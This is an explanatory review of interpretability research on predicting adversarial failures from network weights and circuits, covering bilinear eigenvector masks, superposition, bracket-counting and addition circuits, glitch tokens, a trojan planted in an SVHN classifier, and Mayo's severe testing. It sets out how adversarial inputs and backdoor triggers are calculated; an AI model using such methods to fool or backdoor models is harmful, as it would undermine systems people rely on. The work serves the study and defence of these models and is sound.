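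There is better evidence that the top eigenvectors matter as a group. When the team kept only ten per digit, positive and negative combined, accuracy fell by less than 1%. Networks of the same size trained from different random starting weights also had similar top eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

### Why the mask is not the eigenvector

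One way to push the network towards the answer "3" is to add the top eigenvector for "3" to the image. This raises the score for "3", but it also raises other scores, because digits share strokes and their eigenvectors therefore overlap.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a network scores class A as (*a*·*x*)² with *a* = (1, 0) and class B as (*b*·*x*)² with *b* = (0.6, 0.8). The input (1, 0) gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.36, so the network picks A. If an attacker adds *s* times *b* to the input, *b*·*x* rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + *s*, but *a*·*x* also rises, from 1 to 1 + 0.6*s*. B's score exceeds A's only when *s* is greater than 1, which makes the change longer than the original input.

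Moving in a direction that changes *b*·*x* but not *a*·*x* is more efficient. The vector (0, 1.25) does this, since its product with *a* is 0 and its product with *b* is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Adding *t* times this vector keeps A at 1 and raises B to (0.6 + *t*)². The answer flips once *t* passes 0.4, where the change has length 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5.

The vector comes from the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. If the rows of a matrix are eigenvectors, and none is a combination of the others, the pseudoinverse supplies one vector *mᵢ* for each of them, such that *vᵢ*·*mᵢ* = 1 and *vⱼ*·*mᵢ* = 0 for every other eigenvector in the set. It is also the shortest vector with this property. For two eigenvectors of length 1 whose product *a*·*b* is *c*, the mask for B is

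*m* = (*b* − *ca*) / (1 − *c*²).

This is the part of *b* that does not overlap with *a*, scaled up. A mask for "3" can look quite unlike a 3 because the calculation removes whatever the pattern shares with the others.

The mask's advantage grows with the overlap *c*. Starting from the input *a*, an attacker who moves along *b* must travel a distance of 1 whatever the overlap. With the mask, the distance is √((1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*)), which is 0.5 when *c* is 0.6 and 0.23 when *c* is 0.9. In this toy setting, classes with more similar patterns are therefore easier to swap.

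The mask is still not the shortest route. The table compares four ways of changing the input (1, 0):

| Direction of the change | Both scores at the point where the answer flips | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Along *b* | 2.56 | 1 |
| Along the mask | 1 | 0.5 |
| One straight step along the gradient of B's score minus A's | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| The shortest possible change | 0.64 | 0.447 |

The gradient step must be as long as the mask here, but it lowers A instead of raising B. The shortest change both lowers A and raises B.

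An attacker has to work out the gradient and the shortest change for each input, whereas the mask is always the same. But adding a fixed mask can lower the score it is meant to raise, because squaring discards the sign of a match. The input (−1, 0) also scores 1 for A and 0.36 for B, but there *b*·*x* is −0.6. Adding the mask first lowers B's score to 0, and B overtakes A only when the change reaches length 2. Subtracting the mask works at length 0.5. In general, adding *t* times a mask turns λ(*v*·*x*)² into λ[(*v*·*x*)² + 2*t*(*v*·*x*) + *t*²], and the middle term can help or hinder. A fixed mask is reliable only when *t* is large enough for *t*² to outweigh the middle term.

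### The masks on real digits

Pearce and colleagues made each mask from the pseudoinverse of the top ten positive eigenvectors. They did this without any training or running the network on an image, and needed images only to measure the masks' effect.

Their main example is a mask meant to make the network classify images as the digit 3. They had trained the network on images with added random noise (standard deviation 0.15) to make it harder to fool. The mask does not resemble a 3, although the eigenvector it comes from does. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the mask's pixels, which keeps their values and the mask's overall size but destroys the arrangement. Averaged over masks from the top three eigenvectors, accuracy fell significantly more with the real masks than with the shuffled ones. The real masks also made the network misclassify more images as 3, as intended.

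The second example uses a network trained without noise. Its eigenvectors have large values near the border of the image, where MNIST digits almost never reach. Pearce and colleagues had found in the earlier version that adding noise at every layer during training removed these values and raised accuracy on held-out digits from 98.05% to 98.34%. This suggests that the border values came from overfitting, meaning that the network had learned accidental features of the training images. For the attack, the team kept only the part of the mask that covers outer pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. This border pattern also had a stronger effect than a random one.

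### How much the attacks depend on an interpretation

The border attack fits the adversarial criterion better than the full-mask attack. "This network relies on border pixels that are nearly always blank" is a claim people can understand, and it could be false. They can also use it to decide where to change the image. The attack leaves the digit in the middle unchanged, so there is no doubt about the correct answer.

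The description is much less useful for constructing the full mask. Knowing that an eigenvector resembles a 3 would not enable anyone to draw the mask. A person with only that description would probably draw a faint 3 over the image, and if the result also looked like a 3 to people, it would hardly be an adversarial example. The attack is hand-built in the sense that the team calculated it directly, but they calculated it from the list of eigenvectors, not from anyone's account of what the eigenvectors show.

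The comparison with shuffled masks supports the idea that one pattern among several thousand has enough influence on real images to change the network's answer. If every mask had failed, that idea would have been in doubt, but the decomposition would still hold because it is an algebraic identity. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to recover a hidden labelling rule, which is separate evidence that eigenvectors can reveal what a network computes.

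However, shuffling the mask's pixels is a lenient baseline for the first network, because it produces something close to random noise, which the team had trained that network to withstand. A smooth pattern of the same size might do more damage than shuffled pixels even if it weren't calculated from the weights. Flipping the mask left to right would be a harder comparison because the mask would stay smooth. Adding the plain eigenvector at the same size would show how much the pseudoinverse contributes.

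Pearce and colleagues did not compare their masks with an optimised attack either. That comparison would be especially informative here, because the gradient of a class score in a single bilinear layer is

2*Qx* = 2Σᵢ λᵢ(*vᵢ*·*x*)*vᵢ*.

The gradient is a mixture of the same eigenvectors, in proportions that depend on the image. It also includes the negative eigenvectors, which the masks leave out and which can decide the network's answer. In one case study, a badly drawn 5 activates the positive patterns for "5", "6" and "8" about equally, and the network classifies it correctly because the negative patterns suppress "5" the least. If a search for a single fixed mask found a far better one than the calculated masks, the top positive eigenvectors would be missing much of what makes the network fragile. The calculated masks would be stronger evidence than they are now if they worked nearly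 as well as the best mask the search found.

The team also connects the masks with non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that small changes can disrupt.

### Calculating failures in ordinary networks

Most networks are not bilinear, but people can approximate them with functions that are as easy to take apart. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, did this for an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They assumed that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or a mixture of them with one for each digit. Under this assumption, the best linear approximation to a network *f* has the coefficients

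β = Cov[*x*]⁻¹ Cov[*f*(*x*), *x*],

and they could calculate both factors from the weights and the distribution's means and covariances without running the network on samples. The best quadratic approximation was too expensive to calculate exactly for the mixture, so they started from a simpler formula and adjusted the result by gradient descent. It accounted for over 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

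A linear function from 784 pixels to ten scores can depend on at most ten directions in the space of images. Belrose and Rigg's attack ranks these directions by importance with a singular value decomposition and deletes them from every test picture, starting with the most important. After four deletions, the original ReLU network classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly. After all ten, it did about as well as random guessing, although people could still read the digits.

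This attack tests its interpretation more severely than the bilinear masks do, because an approximation can be wrong about the network. Pictures without these directions are unlike anything in the training set, so a formula that fitted only ordinary digits could easily have failed on them. Instead, the network's accuracy fell at nearly the same rate as the approximations' accuracy. The prediction is fairly broad, though, because it covers only the network's failure and not which wrong digit it will choose. Deleting ten unrelated directions would be a useful control, since it would show how much missing information affects the network in general.

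Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, included a control of this kind. They, too, studied ReLU networks on MNIST, but they calculated directions separately for each image. Let *z* be the list of values that enters a layer's ReLU functions, and let *v* be the negative part of *z*, scaled to length 1. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which is the same as removing the component of *z* along *v*:

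ReLU(*z*) = *z* − *v*(*v*·*z*).

Each hidden layer thus yields one vector. Multiplying that vector by the transposes of the earlier weight matrices gives a direction in image space. A network with *L* weight matrices has at most *L* − 1 such directions for a given image. Finding them takes one forward pass and no gradients with respect to the image.

Johnson and Rim then took adversarial changes that succeeded 28.01% of the time and removed the part of each that lay along these directions. The success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. So much of the effect of these small attacks comes from a few directions that anyone can calculate from the weights and one forward pass.

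They used the result to train more robust networks. The usual method searches for a damaging change at every training step, often using 40 gradient steps. Their method instead penalises the network for responding along the calculated directions, which takes as much computation as 2.8 gradient steps. It matched 40-step training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's length. It did worse for larger changes, where the set of active neurons changes and the calculation no longer describes the network.

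Nobody had to describe what any of these directions look like. Johnson and Rim offer their expansion as an account of how adversarial examples arise, but it describes the whole network's sensitivity mathematically, without a human-readable claim about what the network has learned from the digits. An attack calculated without search therefore doesn't necessarily depend on an interpretation, because the calculation can be as mechanical as a search.

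### More than one layer

The eigenvector method is straightforward for one layer because the class scores supply the output directions. For a network with several bilinear layers, the earlier version by Pearce and colleagues proposed repeating the decomposition, using each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it. The number of patterns then grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 300 eigenvectors per output direction, two layers give 300 × 300 = 90,000 patterns for every digit.

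Most of the eigenvectors may not matter. In a two-layer MNIST network, the second layer typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvector for each digit. For "6", the positive one responds to sharp lines specific to that digit, while the negative one also responds to vague 6-like shapes. The researchers hypothesized that this helps the network reject other digits that resemble a 6. It also implies that the network could be made to fail by smudging a real 6 until the sharp lines are gone but people can still read it, which should greatly reduce the score for "6".

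In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer bilinear network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network. They could not reuse the single-layer method directly. But after simplifying the network, they found that about 90% of the interaction strength in its first two layers came from products with a constant input, which makes those layers almost linear. They could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where the eigenvectors looked like clear digits. A mask calculated from these patterns would be a useful test, because the layers might not be almost linear for unusual images. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret because their layers interact in more complex ways.

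The middle layers of a language model have no labelled outputs, such as digits, from which to start the analysis. Pearce and colleagues instead took their output directions from features that sparse autoencoders had learned from the network's activations on a large body of text, so the analysis depends on data again. In one experiment, they approximated each learned feature with two eigenvectors and measured how well the approximation correlated with the feature's activation. The average correlation was 0.17 for a briefly trained autoencoder and 0.59 for one trained 16 times as long, although the reconstruction error had hardly changed. An analyst who used the first autoencoder would have concluded that the layer's weights are much harder to summarise than they are. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the usual linear features with quadratic ones, but these also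 come from a network's activations.

It is also uncertain how many large models will ever have bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that gated layers with a nonlinear function remain the default. An existing model can probably be converted to bilinear layers, although the survey concludes that the model has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, during 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had kept the function, and they had tried only one schedule. Bilinear layers may still reduce quality somewhat. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that they sometimes lag behind standard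 layers in performance and data efficiency, and proposes a different function meant to close the gap while keeping the weights readable.

### From a changed class to a failing input

Weights can also reveal a failure that ordinary test images do not trigger. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan in a single-layer bilinear network for SVHN. They stamped a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the training pictures and labelled those pictures "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, but accuracy on clean pictures did not reveal the trojan.

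The team compared saved copies of the network from before and after the trojan, using a similarity measure calculated from the weights alone. They took the average similarity between copies from the same period and subtracted the average between copies from different periods, so a larger gap means a clearer change. The gap was 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the part of the weights that determines the score for "9". It was only 0.09 when they compared the networks' outputs on clean pictures instead.

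This identifies the affected class even when nobody knows the trigger, but it requires a copy of the network from before the change and does not reveal the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to particular components. To build a failing input, someone would still have to work out what the trigger looks like. They could subtract the old interaction matrix for "9" from the new one and calculate the eigenvectors of the difference. If a small diamond appeared in the corner of one of them, they could draw it on a clean picture and check whether the network answers "9".

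## Can a described mechanism predict failures before anyone searches for them?

People who know the steps by which a network does a task can often work out where those steps will fail. They can then write down an input that should make the network fail, and run the network only to check the prediction. Gao and colleagues did this with the circuit that their small language model uses to close Python lists.

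### Counting brackets by averaging

Most language models are transformers, networks built around attention heads. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues began by making transformers that are easier to describe. They trained them on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit during training until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, but their circuits are much smaller. When an automatic procedure removed every part a task didn't need, the remaining circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those from dense models.

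In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". The circuit works in three steps.

1. An opening bracket switches on a signal, the bracket detector, that stays off for other tokens.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the text so far. Attention heads usually give some tokens more weight than others, but this one weights them all about equally.
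3. A head in a later layer compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model answers "]]", and otherwise it answers "]".

Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. If *k* of the *n* tokens so far are opening brackets, the average is *k*/*n*. The model needs *k*, but the last step receives only *k*/*n*, so an attacker can cause errors by changing *k* or *n*.

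Raising *k* should make a flat list look nested. If a flat list has one opening bracket in 20 tokens, the average is 0.05. Three stray opening brackets in a comment before the list raise it to 4/23, or 0.17. Raising *n* should make a nested list look flat. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, while a flat list with one in ten tokens has an average of 0.1. No threshold can classify both lists correctly. If the threshold is below 0.05, the model will close the short flat list with "]]". If it is above 0.1, the model will close the long nested list with "]". If it is between 0.05 and 0.1, the model will make both mistakes.

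Both failures occurred: the model closed a flat list with "]]" when a code comment contained unmatched brackets, and it closed long nested lists with "]". Gao and colleagues ran the long lists through the whole model, which matters because a circuit found by pruning may lack parts that are active on unusual inputs. The averaged signal shrank in proportion to 1/*n*, and the errors closely followed its strength. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

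These are good predictions by the standards of the adversarial criterion. The team derived them from the circuit, specified the wrong answer, and in one case gave a rate at which the signal should fall. But the task allows only two answers, so specifying the wrong one is easy. The team also didn't calculate how long a list must be before the answer changes, or say how often either attack works.

It is harder to tell how much the circuit contributed. Gao and colleagues call the dilution attack surprising, but someone who had never seen the circuit might well guess that a small model loses track of long lists. That guess would also explain why dense models fail. The circuit also supports two more specific predictions that don't follow from that guess. Because the circuit averages, thirty tokens of irrelevant comment before a nested list should do as much harm as thirty extra tokens inside it.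 And because none of its three steps subtracts closing brackets, a complete list earlier in the file should mislead the model as much as stray brackets do.

The team also traced a circuit for closing quotation marks and another for remembering a variable's type, but describes attacks only on the bracket circuit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that even partial explanations of the more complicated behaviours are "predictive of model behavior".

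### Carries that travel too far

Quirke and Barez (*Understanding Addition in Transformers*, 2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to choose the thousands digit before it has written the hundreds, tens or units, any of which could produce a carry that changes it. People avoid this problem by adding from the right.

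According to Quirke and Barez, the model calculates each middle digit from three columns. It adds the two digits in the column itself, then adds 1 if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to exactly 9 and the one after it sums to 10 or more. For 45 + 55, the units sum to 10 and the tens to 9, so the rule correctly makes the hundreds digit 1, and the answer is 100.

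In 445 + 555, the tens and the hundreds each sum to 9, so the carry from the units passes through both to the thousands. The model calculates the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens. Without the carry from the units, neither column produces a carry, so the model should output 0 for the thousands digit. The other digits are correctly 0, so the rule implies that the model will answer 0 instead of 1,000.

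Quirke and Barez found that the model's loss, the measure of error used in training, was low when a carry passed through one column of this kind and high when it passed through more. A second model, trained with a different random start and optimisation algorithm, had the same weakness. They did not report how often the models get such sums wrong, or whether the wrong answers are the ones the rule implies. Comparing the wrong answers with those the rule implies would be a much more severe test, because a five-digit sum has 200,000 possible answers.

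The paper states that its analysis predicted the failure and that experiments then confirmed it. But its graphs of the training loss also show the problem and appear before the finished rule, so the prediction may not have been entirely independent of the data. Most people who knew only that the model writes from left to right would expect long carries to be difficult. The rule adds an exact boundary between one column and two.

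*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes the same boundary in the earlier model, along with later models that get past it. The later models classify each column as certain to produce a carry, certain not to, or undecided, and settle the undecided ones before they write the first digit of the answer. The failure therefore came from the procedure the earlier model had learned, and models that write from left to right can avoid it.

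### Repeating the right name

A description can also correctly predict the direction of an effect but be badly wrong about its size. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They described a circuit that finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other, "Mary".

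Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passage should make the model more likely to favor the wrong name, because both names then occur twice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of passages in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the share was 0.4%, which rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would have had the same effect. They admit, though, that people could have found these examples without the circuit, with enough effort.

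If the model followed only the circuit's rule, it would have no basis for choosing between the names when both are repeated, and would be wrong about half the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that its average scores on such passages still corresponded to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the correct name. They then wrote passages in which the correct name occurs three times and the other twice. By their reading of the rule, the model should now choose the wrong name, but the odds were still about 3 to 1 in favour of the correct one. Without a prediction of how large the effect should be, the original attack would have looked like a clear success.

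### Tokens that training hardly touched

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) predicted failures from a much simpler interpretation, namely that a model has learned almost nothing about a particular token. A language model can read only the tokens in a fixed vocabulary. Engineers usually build that vocabulary separately from the model, using a smaller set of texts, so the model's training text hardly ever contains some tokens, such as the well-known "SolidGoldMagikarp". When people type such a token, the model may produce nonsense.

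The weights show which tokens these are. Each token has an embedding, a list of weights that represents it when it enters the network. In many models, training adjusts an embedding only when its token appears, while weight decay may shrink all the weights slightly at every step. The embedding of an unseen token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value. The length of the embedding is less informative in models that use the same weights for input and output tokens. For those models, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's weights resemble the average for tokens they knew to be unused.

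They ranked the tokens in this way and tested the most suspicious 2%. In each test, a repetitive prompt made it easy for the model to produce the token. They counted a token as a failure if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

For one model, OLMo, they also tested the entire vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed. The 993 tokens ranked most suspicious included 175 of these, whereas 993 tokens chosen at random would have included about four. The ranking was made before the tests, and the full count shows that 818 of its warnings were false and that it missed 16 failures. None of the attacks on circuits includes a similar count of false warnings and missed failures.

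Knowing the vocabulary would not have been enough to predict these failures. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but "SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed failures for GPT-J and not for GPT-2. The ranking does not predict how many of the suspicious tokens will fail or what the model will write instead. In a model called Jamba, 6 of 1,280 suspicious tokens failed, while in one version of Qwen1.5, 2,450 of 2,966 did. The interpretation covers one kind of failure and does not explain how the rest of the network works.

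### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

Superposition is a more general explanation. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Changing one feature therefore slightly changes the values the network computes for others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed a connection between superposition and adversarial examples after studying small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first feature affects it. With superposition, they are closer to (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so the other features also affect it slightly.

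Suppose there are 99 other features and ε is 0.1. An attacker who can change the input by a total length *L* can leave the first feature alone and change each of the others by about *L*/10, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each change adds about 0.01*L* to the first output, so together they add almost *L*. Changing just the first feature by *L* would add only slightly more.

Elhage and colleagues used the weights to calculate the best attack on each feature, then chose the most damaging one. They had first tried gradient descent, but it worked poorly when the features were very sparse, meaning that each was zero on nearly every input. The networks' ReLU units were then off about 99% of the time, so the search had almost no gradient to follow. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely tracked the number of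 features per dimension.

They also listed three other things that should follow if superposition causes adversarial examples. Robust networks should perform worse, because they can store fewer features, and they should be easier to interpret. Researchers already had evidence for both, so these were explanations more than predictions. The third, which was more open to being proved wrong, was that attacks should transfer between networks if correlations in the data lead the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

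In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the connection between superposition and adversarial examples in both directions. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and a real image classifier, ResNet18.

| What they varied | Network | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, by making features rarer | Toy | Vulnerability to attack | It rose with superposition, apart from one dip |
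| Robustness, by training on attacked inputs | Toy | Features per dimension | It fell |
| Robustness, by comparing versions trained against attacks of different sizes | ResNet18 | Reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders | It was lower for more robust versions |

The toy experiments are stronger because Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition directly. They predicted the direction of each effect but not its size, and they didn't expect the dip, which occurred where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Networks trained on attacked inputs were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Both findings imply that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same toy model to study how robustness affects superposition.

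Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 or measure it directly. Instead, they measured a sparse autoencoder's error in reconstructing the network's activations, reasoning that the error should be higher when more features overlap. The error was lower in robust networks. They could think of no other reason for this, and argued that their hypothesis deserves credit for a surprising prediction. Another possible explanation is that training on attacked images makes a network's activations vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap.

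They also expected attacked images to activate more features than clean ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. A theory that predicted this difference would be much more informative than the claim that attacks exploit interference.

### A formula for the best attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the attack itself should look like. Let *h* be a layer's activations and *vᵢ* the direction, of length 1, that represents feature *i*. If feature *i* is present with strength *aᵢ*, the network's reading of feature *j* is

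*vⱼ*·*h* = *aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(*vᵢ*·*vⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. It is usually small because few features are present at once, but an attacker can combine features that rarely occur together.

Their toy task has several classes, each with its own inputs that count as evidence for it. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The team can recalculate this answer exactly after any change to the inputs, so they know which changes are adversarial. The network uses a matrix *E* to compress the inputs into a vector *h* with fewer dimensions. It then calculates the score for class *c* as *w*_c_·*h*, where *w*_c_ is a list of weights for that class.

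Suppose an attacker wants to move the answer from class *s* to class *t* with a change δ of limited length. The best choice points in the direction

δ ∝ *E*ᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ).

The change adds *E*δ to the activations, so the gap between the two scores grows by (*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)·*E*δ. This equals the dot product of δ with the fixed vector *E*ᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ), so it is largest when δ points in the same direction as that vector.

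The formula can give odd results that would be hard to explain from the inputs alone. Suppose there are two dimensions, class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and the network reads and writes each class along the same direction. To turn a 1 into a 2, the attacker pushes the activations along (−1, 1). The products of this push with the directions for classes 1 and 2 are −1 and 1. If class 3 lies at (0.71, 0.71), its product is 0, and the attack doesn't change its inputs. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), its product is −1.41, so the attack changes its inputs more than those for either class involved in the error.

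Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks predicted by the formula with those found by gradient search. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. The formula gives a quantitative prediction of every change to the input before any search.

But this test was almost impossible to fail. The toy network is linear, so the vector *E*ᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ) is the gradient of the gap between the two scores. A gradient search follows a mixture of these gradients, one for each rival class, so close agreement should be expected. Searches without access to gradients were a slightly harder test. For the largest network, two of them reached similarities of 0.79 and 0.55.

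The team's other toy experiments could more easily have contradicted its explanation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class a direction at right angles to the others, and the team found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When the team forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

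They also tested a suggestion about transfer from Elhage and colleagues. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the angles between them are the same, so the formula gives the same attack for both networks even though their weights differ. The team trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Elhage and colleagues had predicted only the direction of this effect, but they did so four years before the test, and the algebra did not guarantee that training would produce matching arrangements.

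### From toy networks to photographs

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They made the networks compress each image into two to ten dimensions just before the final scores. They used only the final weights to calculate how an attack from one class to another should affect the scores of the other eight. They then found attacks by gradient search and estimated their actual effects on those scores. In one case, an attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

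The average correlation between the predicted and estimated effects was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. The team had predicted this decline, because more dimensions mean less interference. The 0.89 is partly a result of the set-up, since in two dimensions there are few ways to push an image from one class towards another. A version without the explicit compression is more informative. The team increased weight decay until most of the variation in the activations fell within 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

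All of these attacks were found by optimisation. The formula gives a direction in the compressed layer, but finding pixels that push the activations in that direction means working back through twelve layers with gradients. So for photographs, the theory predicts some properties of optimised attacks, but the attacks themselves still have to be found by search.

Superposition among the classes explains only part of these networks' fragility. Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but the vision transformers remained about as easy to fool. Their accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while their accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. In the toy task, by contrast, giving the network as many dimensions as classes had removed adversarial examples altogether. Stevinson and colleagues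 argue from these figures that the fragility is not simply a lack of capacity, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. With ten dimensions, most attacks must exploit something other than the overlap between classes in the final layer. It could be superposition in earlier layers, but nobody has a list of the features there from which to calculate an attack.

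## Does a working attack show that the interpretation is right?

A working attack can be weak evidence for the interpretation behind it, because networks are so easy to fool. Gradient search can find adversarial examples without any interpretation, and a person with a false one can also succeed, by luck or because the input exploits a weakness they don't know about. A successful attack therefore supports an interpretation only to the extent that success would have been unlikely if the interpretation were false.

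### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) states this general rule about evidence as two conditions in *Severe Testing*. To support a hypothesis, the data must agree with it, and it must be highly probable that the hypothesis would have done worse on the test if it were false. The word "severity" comes from Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to try to refute their theories, but in Mayo's view he never worked the idea out adequately. She requires that the test be capable of finding flaws, not just that scientists sincerely try to find them.

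How severely an attack tests an interpretation depends on the whole procedure, not only the result. Suppose two teams publish the same picture of a bee with a traffic light, which the network classifies as a fly. The first team predicted the error and tried one object. The second tried a hundred objects and then thought of a reason for the error. Only the first team's interpretation has passed a severe test.

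Mayo also warns against comparing a hypothesis with too few alternatives. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so the claim that 90% of swans are white fits the evidence infinitely better. But the swan is very weak evidence against the claim that 30% of swans are white. Similarly, an attack may refute the claim that a neuron has no effect on the "dog" score and still be consistent with many different accounts of that effect.

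Other researchers have begun to design tests of AI systems on this principle. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intended as a hypothesis, and proposes a test that the algorithm would probably fail if the claim were false.

### One try and ten tries

An example with invented numbers shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a researcher gives an interpretation a 30% chance of being true. An attack built from it works 90% of the time if the interpretation is true, and 10% of the time, by luck, if it is false.

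Out of 1,000 such interpretations, 300 are true and produce 270 successful attacks. The other 700 are false and produce 70 successful attacks. So 270 of the 340 successes come from true interpretations, and one success on one try raises the researcher's belief that the interpretation is right from 30% to about 79%.

Now suppose the researcher tries up to ten inputs and publishes the one that works. The chance that at least one of ten works by luck is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the 700 false interpretations lead to about 456 successes. If the true ones still lead to 270, a success raises belief in the interpretation only to about 37%. Extra tries might also lead to successes for more of the true interpretations, but even if all 300 succeeded, the figure would be only about 40%.

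The same arithmetic covers other ways of getting a success:

| How the researcher gets the success | Chance if the interpretation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| One try on a more fragile network | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| Best of ten tries | 90% | 65% | 37% |
| Gradient search on the final input | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 30% |

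In the last row, the success tells the researcher nothing, which is the reason for insisting on hand-built inputs.

The third row resembles what happened with the traffic light, since Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten natural patches for most attacks. Researchers may not need to try fewer if they report every result. In the illustration, if the ten tries are independent, a true interpretation should work about nine times. A false one has about a 39% chance of working exactly once, while a true one would almost never do so badly. One success in ten would therefore come close to refuting the interpretation, although the same success would seem to support it if the failures went unreported.

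Mayo would not accept the last column as a measure of severity, which concerns how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Mayo also criticises the Bayes factor test, a popular Bayesian method that compares only how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. The result is the same whether a researcher thought of the hypothesis before seeing the data or made it up afterwards to fit them. The illustration avoids this problem only because it counts the nine unpublished tries as part of the evidence, which a reader who sees just the successful picture can't do.

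### Fixing the prediction and measuring luck

Researchers can prevent unreported tries by writing down their prediction, the number of attempts and the standard for success before they begin. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical pass marks before the analysis. It argues that a claim that misses such a mark has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. According to the paper, some of its most useful results came from these pass marks. One was that attribution patching, a shortcut for estimating what an edit to the network would do, gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training.

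Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration, publishing a plan in advance, does not make a test's severity easier to judge when researchers may deviate from the plan. Each deviation raises the chance of a false success by an unknown amount. This is less of a problem for attacks on a network than in most sciences, because running the network again takes little effort. Researchers who had to change their plan can write a new one and repeat the test on new images.

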